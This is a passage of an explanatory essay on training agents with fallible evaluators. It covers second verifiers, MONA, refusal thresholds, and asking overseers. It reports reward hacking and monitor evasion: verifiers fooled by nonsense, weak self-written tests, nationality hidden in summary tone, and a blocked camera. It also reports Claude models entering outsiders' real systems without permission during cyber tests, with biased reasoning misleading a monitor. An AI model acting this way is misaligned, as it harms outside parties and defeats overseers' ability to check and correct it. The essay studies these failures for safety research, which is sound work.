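Developers can also leave the evaluator and the agent unchanged and have a second evaluator recheck low scores. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested this on answers to mathematics problems. A rule-based program checked each answer, and a language model rechecked only the answers the program rejected. The researchers used GPT-4o's judgments as the standard, after confirming that these closely matched two people's judgments on 1,000 examples.

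Their averages for several second verifiers imply roughly the following results for every 100 right answers that the rules had rejected. The last column gives the highest average score on six benchmarks that a model reached during training with each combination of rules and second verifier. A model trained with rules alone reached 55.0.

| Second verifier | Right answers recovered | Wrong answers newly accepted | Trained model's best score |
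|---|---|---|---|
| Small reasoning model | 49 | 23 | 57.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 62 | 23 | 55.6 |
| general-verifier | 86 | 10 | 57.0 |
| xVerify-3B | 78 | 9 | Not reported |

With the small reasoning model, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 0.5% to 1.4% on one set of problems and from 1.2% to 4.6% on a harder set. Training with it still raised the final score by 2.3 points, but took 25.7% longer.

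The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on the fixed test but worked less well for training the model. After about 450 steps, the model learned that this verifier would accept a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long string of nonsense. The model's rewards rose sharply while its real accuracy fell. In a similar experiment on general science, a model trained with this verifier scored 35.9%, below the untrained model's 36.4%. Training with rules alone reached 41.4%, and adding general-verifier raised this to 45.0%.

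Huang and colleagues also tried 13 tricks for getting wrong answers accepted. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, one small mathematics model accepted it 77.9% of the time, while xVerify-3B accepted it only 1.1% of the time. xVerify gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, and the researchers think this leaves less for a misleading answer to influence. In training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Larger models were usually, but not always, harder to fool.

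The benefit of rechecking also depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose a second verifier rechecks the answers rejected by the earlier evaluator, which rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones. The second verifier accepts half of the wrongly rejected answers and 5% of the correctly rejected ones. If the agent is right 20% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers, rechecking recovers 10 right ones and accepts 39 wrong ones. If the agent is right 80% of the time, rechecking recovers 40 right ones and accepts 10 wrong ones.

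If the errors were random, this second verifier would barely change the speed of learning. The false rejection rate would fall from 10% to 5%, but the false acceptance rate would rise from 2% to 6.9%, so $J$ would go from 0.88 to 0.881. A second verifier therefore needs to be very good at recognizing wrong answers, since it will check many of them.

Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a small model that rechecks rejected answers, and it added only 6% to training time. They thought the two larger models from their earlier measurements would take too many resources to run throughout training. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues didn't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers, so its risks are harder to judge than its gains.

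Gupta and Joshi also describe using a second verifier on only about 10% of the rejected answers. Developers estimate the false rejection rate from this sample and adjust the training updates to compensate. In a test where the verifier rejected certain formats, this raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2, but the gains with real verifiers were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The adjustment assumes that every right answer is equally likely to be rejected. If an evaluator always rejects one sound strategy, a correction based on the average rate may not offset the penalty on that strategy.

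### Accepting other correct solutions

It is often easier to fix the original checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, one audit rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms and tested four configurations of common checkers on them. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewritten answers, and the most flexible accepted 95.2%. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures on answers it should have handled. Developers can fix such errors without a second model.

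Making a checker more flexible can also make it too lenient. The same audit found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. That tolerance may be harmless for an estimated distance, but it is wrong when the question asks for an exact count.

For software, a more flexible test would check what the program does without requiring the names or structure of the original fix. In the pylint case, the test could run pylint on a sample file and look for the type hints in the diagram, without importing `get_annotation`. Someone who knows the software well is best placed to decide which details users depend on. Similarly, a test for the delivery robot should record when the parcel arrives, not whether the robot passed a sensor on the bridge.

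Test writers can check their work with several correct solutions from programmers who haven't seen the original fix. Suppose a test contains an unnecessary requirement that 30% of correct solutions would violate. The chance that five independent solutions all satisfy it is

$$0.7^5 \approx 17\%,$$

so the five solutions would reveal the problem about 83% of the time. The original fix can't reveal it, because the test's author wrote the test to match that fix. The writers also need to try plausible wrong solutions, or they may remove requirements that matter.

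There is less evidence for this approach than for rechecking. Gupta and Joshi report that when language models wrote new tests to repair weak ones, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution. This suggests developers should check model-written tests before relying on them, but it doesn't show how much better human experts would do.

Testing the agent's results also makes its explanation less important, since nothing the robot says can change its arrival time. But setting the right test still requires knowing what is possible. With a 12-minute limit, the detour would pass while the bridge is closed, and would still pass after the bridge reopened and a 4-minute trip became possible.

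### Withholding disputed verdicts

When evaluators disagree about an answer, developers can leave it out of training. Consider again the group of eight answers in which four are right and the verifier rejects one of those. If a second verifier accepts the rejected answer, the developers can withhold its reward and compare only the other seven:

| | Correct verdicts | Mistaken rejection | Disputed answer withheld |
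|---|---|---|---|
| Three undisputed right answers | +0.5 | +0.625 | +0.57 |
| Disputed right answer | +0.5 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Four wrong answers | −0.5 | −0.375 | −0.43 |

If training withholds the reward whenever the verifiers disagree, it no longer penalizes a correct answer they dispute, but it doesn't credit that answer either. For example, if the verifiers always disagree about answers in the form "0.5", training no longer directly penalizes that form. But wrong answers on which the verifiers disagree also escape the penalty, and the model learns nothing from a question if all its answers are disputed.

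Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which most of the answers that verifiers disagreed about were wrong. In such a case, withholding the verdict would mostly let wrong answers go unpenalized, and developers might do better to check a sample by hand first. If the sample shows that one kind of answer is usually right, they can correct how the verifier judges that kind.

Developers can also give doubtful verdicts less weight instead of discarding them. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, models trained without an answer key, using their own most common answers instead. When a second verifier accepted an answer, it was right only 25% to 39% of the time. Using its verdicts to adjust the weight of each answer improved results for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using them to discard answers made results worse. This finding may not carry over to a checker that has an answer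 key.

Neither method depends on the agent's explanation unless the evaluators read it, but both need evaluators that make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading AI judges made such similar errors that together they were worth only about two independent votes. If all the judges rely on the same outdated map, they won't disagree about the errors it causes, so there will be no disputed judgments to withhold.

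## When to penalize a strategy that may be sound

Rechecking an answer or withholding a verdict helps only if nothing goes wrong in the meantime. When an action could do serious damage, an evaluator may have to refuse it before anyone knows whether it is sound. Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 show why refusing can be reasonable, because in those cases the agents were the ones that misunderstood the environment.

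### Four incidents in which the agent was wrong

All four incidents happened during cybersecurity tests in which a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice network. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. In each incident, the model entered real systems that belonged to outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case, in which British government testers had deliberately switched on internet access.

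In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had regularly called the internet a simulation. Its September assessment revised that view. The company now thinks it relied too much on what the models said they believed, which also differed between them:

| Model | What it said | What it discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Strong evidence that it was real |
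| Internal research model | The internet was a complete replica | Most of the results of its own tests |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company that was part of the exercise | The lack of any permission to attack it |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The targets were part of the exercise | The chance that they belonged to outsiders |

Researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that the system was real by showing fresh copies of the model each output from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only three of them, or 1%, as such signs.

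When researchers replayed one of Mythos 5's decisions with clearer signs of a real system, the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. It reliably gave up that route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

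Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. It is less concerned about the Opus 4.6 incident, in which the model tried eight times to abandon the task but the command for doing so didn't work.

A strategy based on a false belief can still be sound if the agent couldn't have known better. These models had good reason to doubt their beliefs, so their strategies were unsound. The testers also held a false belief, that the network was closed, but the models had evidence that the testers lacked.

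### The argument for refusing when in doubt

The argument for refusing an unconfirmed strategy has three premises:

1. The evaluator can't tell in time whether the strategy is sound or harmful.
2. If it is harmful, the loss may be large and irreversible.
3. If it is sound, refusing it costs little, because a safe alternative is nearly as good.

Let $p$ be the probability that the strategy is sound, $g$ the gain over the safe alternative if it is, and $L$ the loss if it isn't. Allowing the strategy is worth $pg - (1-p)L$ on average, so the evaluator should allow it only if

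$$p > \frac{L}{L+g}.$$

Suppose workers put up a temporary bridge beside the closed one. Crossing it would take the delivery robot 4 minutes, 6 fewer than the detour. But if the bridge can't bear the robot's weight, the owner will lose the equivalent of 120 minutes of deliveries in the accident. The loss $L$ is then 20 times the gain $g$, and the robot should cross only if the bridge is more than about 95% likely to hold. If the loss were 100 times the gain, the threshold would be about 99%.

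An evaluator who follows this rule will knowingly reject many sound strategies. If the bridge is 94% likely to hold, 100 crossings would save 564 minutes in the 94 cases where it holds and lose 720 minutes in the six where it fails. Refusing therefore saves time on average, even though 94 of the 100 refusals reject a sound strategy.

The premises don't always hold. An engineer might be able to inspect the bridge in time, or the owner could test it with a cheap weight instead of the robot. It is also easy to accept the third premise too quickly by counting only one trip. If a single crossing would show whether the bridge is safe for the next 100 trips, the gain is 600 minutes and the threshold falls to about 17%. Refusing everything unfamiliar can therefore waste a lot of time, even if each refusal seems to waste only a little.

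The rule also needs an honest estimate of $p$. When researchers interrupted a replay of the Mythos 5 incident and asked for the probability that the target was real, the model said 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less and gave reasons to continue. If the possible harm was 100 times the gain, a 5% risk was about five times too high, but an agent that revises its own estimate can get past any threshold. When the stakes are high, someone other than the agent should supply the estimate.

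The same reasoning can justify penalizing behavior that is harmless where the evaluator sees it. During training, Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. It was, and nobody lost money, but Anthropic considers such reasoning worrying even when the model is right, because models may not be able to reliably tell a simulation from reality. As with the starlings, whether the habit is good depends on where the agent will use it.

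### Blocking, withholding and punishing

An evaluator can refuse a strategy by blocking the action, giving it no reward, or giving it a negative reward. These teach an agent different things, though people often treat them as the same.

Blocking an action prevents the harm but may not teach the agent to stop trying it. Suppose a gate stops the robot at the temporary bridge, and the robot then takes the detour and delivers the parcel. If the reward depends only on delivery, the robot still receives the full reward, so training doesn't discourage it from trying the bridge again. Agents also react differently to being blocked. In a limited number of replays with a safeguard that blocks dangerous actions, Mythos 5 often tried something similar again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company.

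The effect of a low reward depends on the other rewards, because many training algorithms compare attempts with each other. Suppose the robot makes four attempts. It takes the detour twice and earns 1 each time, fails to deliver once and earns 0, and crosses the unconfirmed bridge once. Subtracting the average reward gives:

| | Crossing earns 0 | Crossing earns −1 | Crossing left out of training |
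|---|---|---|---|
| Each detour | +0.5 | +0.75 | +0.33 |
| Failed delivery | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.67 |
| Crossing | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0 |

Giving the crossing no reward still discourages it as much as failing to deliver is discouraged. A negative reward makes crossing worse than failing and halves the penalty for the failed delivery. A robot that is often unsure which routes count as unconfirmed might learn that not delivering is safer. Developers who don't want to teach the robot anything about the crossing have to leave it out of training, as with the disputed answers in the previous section.

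Punishment can also teach an agent to avoid detection. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. For example, if a monitor scans outgoing code for malicious programs, an agent might learn to compress the code so that the monitor misses it.

Developers can also reward the agent for stopping. Anthropic trains models on some tasks that it has made impossible, where only accepting failure earns a reward. It compared the released Mythos 5 with another model that it had trained from the same unfinished version, using more training of this and related kinds. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the other model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1.

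The agent also needs a way to stop. In another experiment, researchers told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When they replayed the incident from the point where the model's original target went offline, the model gave up within four turns every time.

### Approving a step before its outcome is known

Farquhar and colleagues propose a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), that doesn't require the evaluator to recognize harmful behavior. It targets strategies in which an early step sets up a later one to earn an undeserved reward.

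Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to high rewards later. MONA considers only the reward for the current step:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, a prediction of how useful the action will be. The overseer must not base this approval on what happened after the action. The agent therefore gains nothing from an early step that will make a later one score well, unless the overseer thinks the early step is a good idea. The overseer gives this approval during training, so the finished agent doesn't have to ask for permission.

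Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both:

| Task | Ordinary training taught the agent to | MONA taught the agent to |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Write tests so simple that a bad program passes | Write better tests and programs |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the wording | Decide without it |
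| Push one box into a hole that a camera watches | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Push in one box |

In the programming task, the MONA agent earned a lower reward during training than the agent it was compared with, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the loan task, the researchers made nationality a perfect predictor of the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then used the tone of its description to decide. The MONA agent did about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

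A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality, but the penalty doesn't seem to be why the agent hid nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the agent still used hidden signals. So this experiment doesn't support the comparison with antibiotics, although it shows that an agent can learn to get information past a monitor.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the camera result from the published data. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of runs, while the MONA agent never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

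The researchers designed all three tasks so that cheating would increase the agent's reward. The results show that MONA can prevent this kind of cheating, but not how often it would improve an agent on ordinary tasks.

### What approval costs

MONA also discourages sound strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because the overseer would have to see its value in advance.

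Penalizing sound strategies may do less harm than this example suggests. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) interviews Lindner, one of MONA's creators, and points out that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Filan thinks some of AI's opening moves are better examples, because people understood them only after looking about ten moves ahead. Lindner expects MONA could still produce agents well above human level, since people can recognize good ideas they wouldn't have had themselves.

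Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as an expert from every starting point if the approval for each action equals the total future reward the expert would actually get, on average, from the resulting situation.

The proof doesn't help if the overseer has a false belief. If the delivery robot's overseer thinks the original bridge is open, MONA trains the robot to try it, just as training on mistaken human ratings would. With ordinary training that rewards fast delivery, the robot would find the detour, but MONA preserves the overseer's mistake because the approval can't depend on the late arrivals that would reveal it.

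Letting outcomes affect the approval can bring the cheating back. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone. For the delivery robot, it would be better to inspect the bridge and correct the overseer's map, without basing approval on the robot's results.

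An agent can also learn to earn approval by making a bad step look good, because MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. Filan worries about an overseer who can foresee that a business plan will make money but not that it will do so dishonestly. Lindner accepts that this could happen but thinks it is unlikely. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that a very powerful agent could exploit approval, but says short-sighted training should reduce the problem significantly.

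*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example from outside MONA, a legal model trained with a reward that measured surface features of legal writing and did not penalize declining to answer. The paper proves that never committing to an answer is the best strategy under such a reward. After training, the model used more citations and jargon but hardly ever committed to an answer. On 84 test questions, the share of responses in the required format fell by 79 percentage points, which explains the whole drop in accuracy. The few answers it gave were no less accurate than before, so it may have kept its ability to answer correctly but stopped using it.

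Replacing a reliable overseer with a learned one may also reduce how well the agent performs. In Heath's best run with a learned overseer, the camera agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This was a single run with far less training than in the original experiments, so the agent may not have learned the task, which might also explain why it never cheated.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time because the possible harm was still limited. They made an exception for cases where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. This fits the threshold rule, since giving up some sound strategies makes more sense when the possible loss is larger.

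### Asking before acting

An agent that asks the overseer first may not have to choose between risking harm and giving up a sound strategy. Suppose the temporary bridge is 90% likely to hold and asking takes 1 minute. The table shows the average number of minutes saved compared with taking the detour without asking:

| What the robot does | Minutes saved |
|---|---|
| Crosses without asking | −6.6 |
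| Asks an overseer who knows whether the bridge will hold | 4.4 |
| Asks an overseer who rejects 30% of safe crossings and approves 5% of unsafe ones | 2.2 |
| Asks an overseer who always says no | −1 |
| Asks an overseer who always says yes | −7.6 |

Asking works well if the overseer knows the answer or can find out. Otherwise, the decision still depends on the overseer's mistaken view of the environment, and asking only adds a delay. Asking about everything would also be a form of overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to make its behavior look right. Some agents, like the one in the airline test, have nobody to ask.

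The agent also has to notice that it needs to ask. When researchers replayed key moments of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of runs. When they asked whether it was authorized, it said yes 75% of the time. But when they asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model said every time that it had no permission. Asking where its permission came from was more useful than asking whether it had any.

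The agent's own account can also mislead the overseer. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. An overseer approving a risky action should therefore look at the evidence before reading the agent's argument.

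Developers also have to avoid penalizing useful questions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions and without some early tasks that taught the model to respect boundaries. Employees found this version much more usable, though it did slightly worse on alignment tests. The company now considers leaving out the boundary tasks a mistake. Because the versions differed in both ways, comparing them can't establish whether the penalty for questions did any harm. But whether a question is unnecessary depends on what the evaluator thinks the agent should already know, so an evaluator who misunderstands the environment could penalize a question that would have corrected the misunderstanding.
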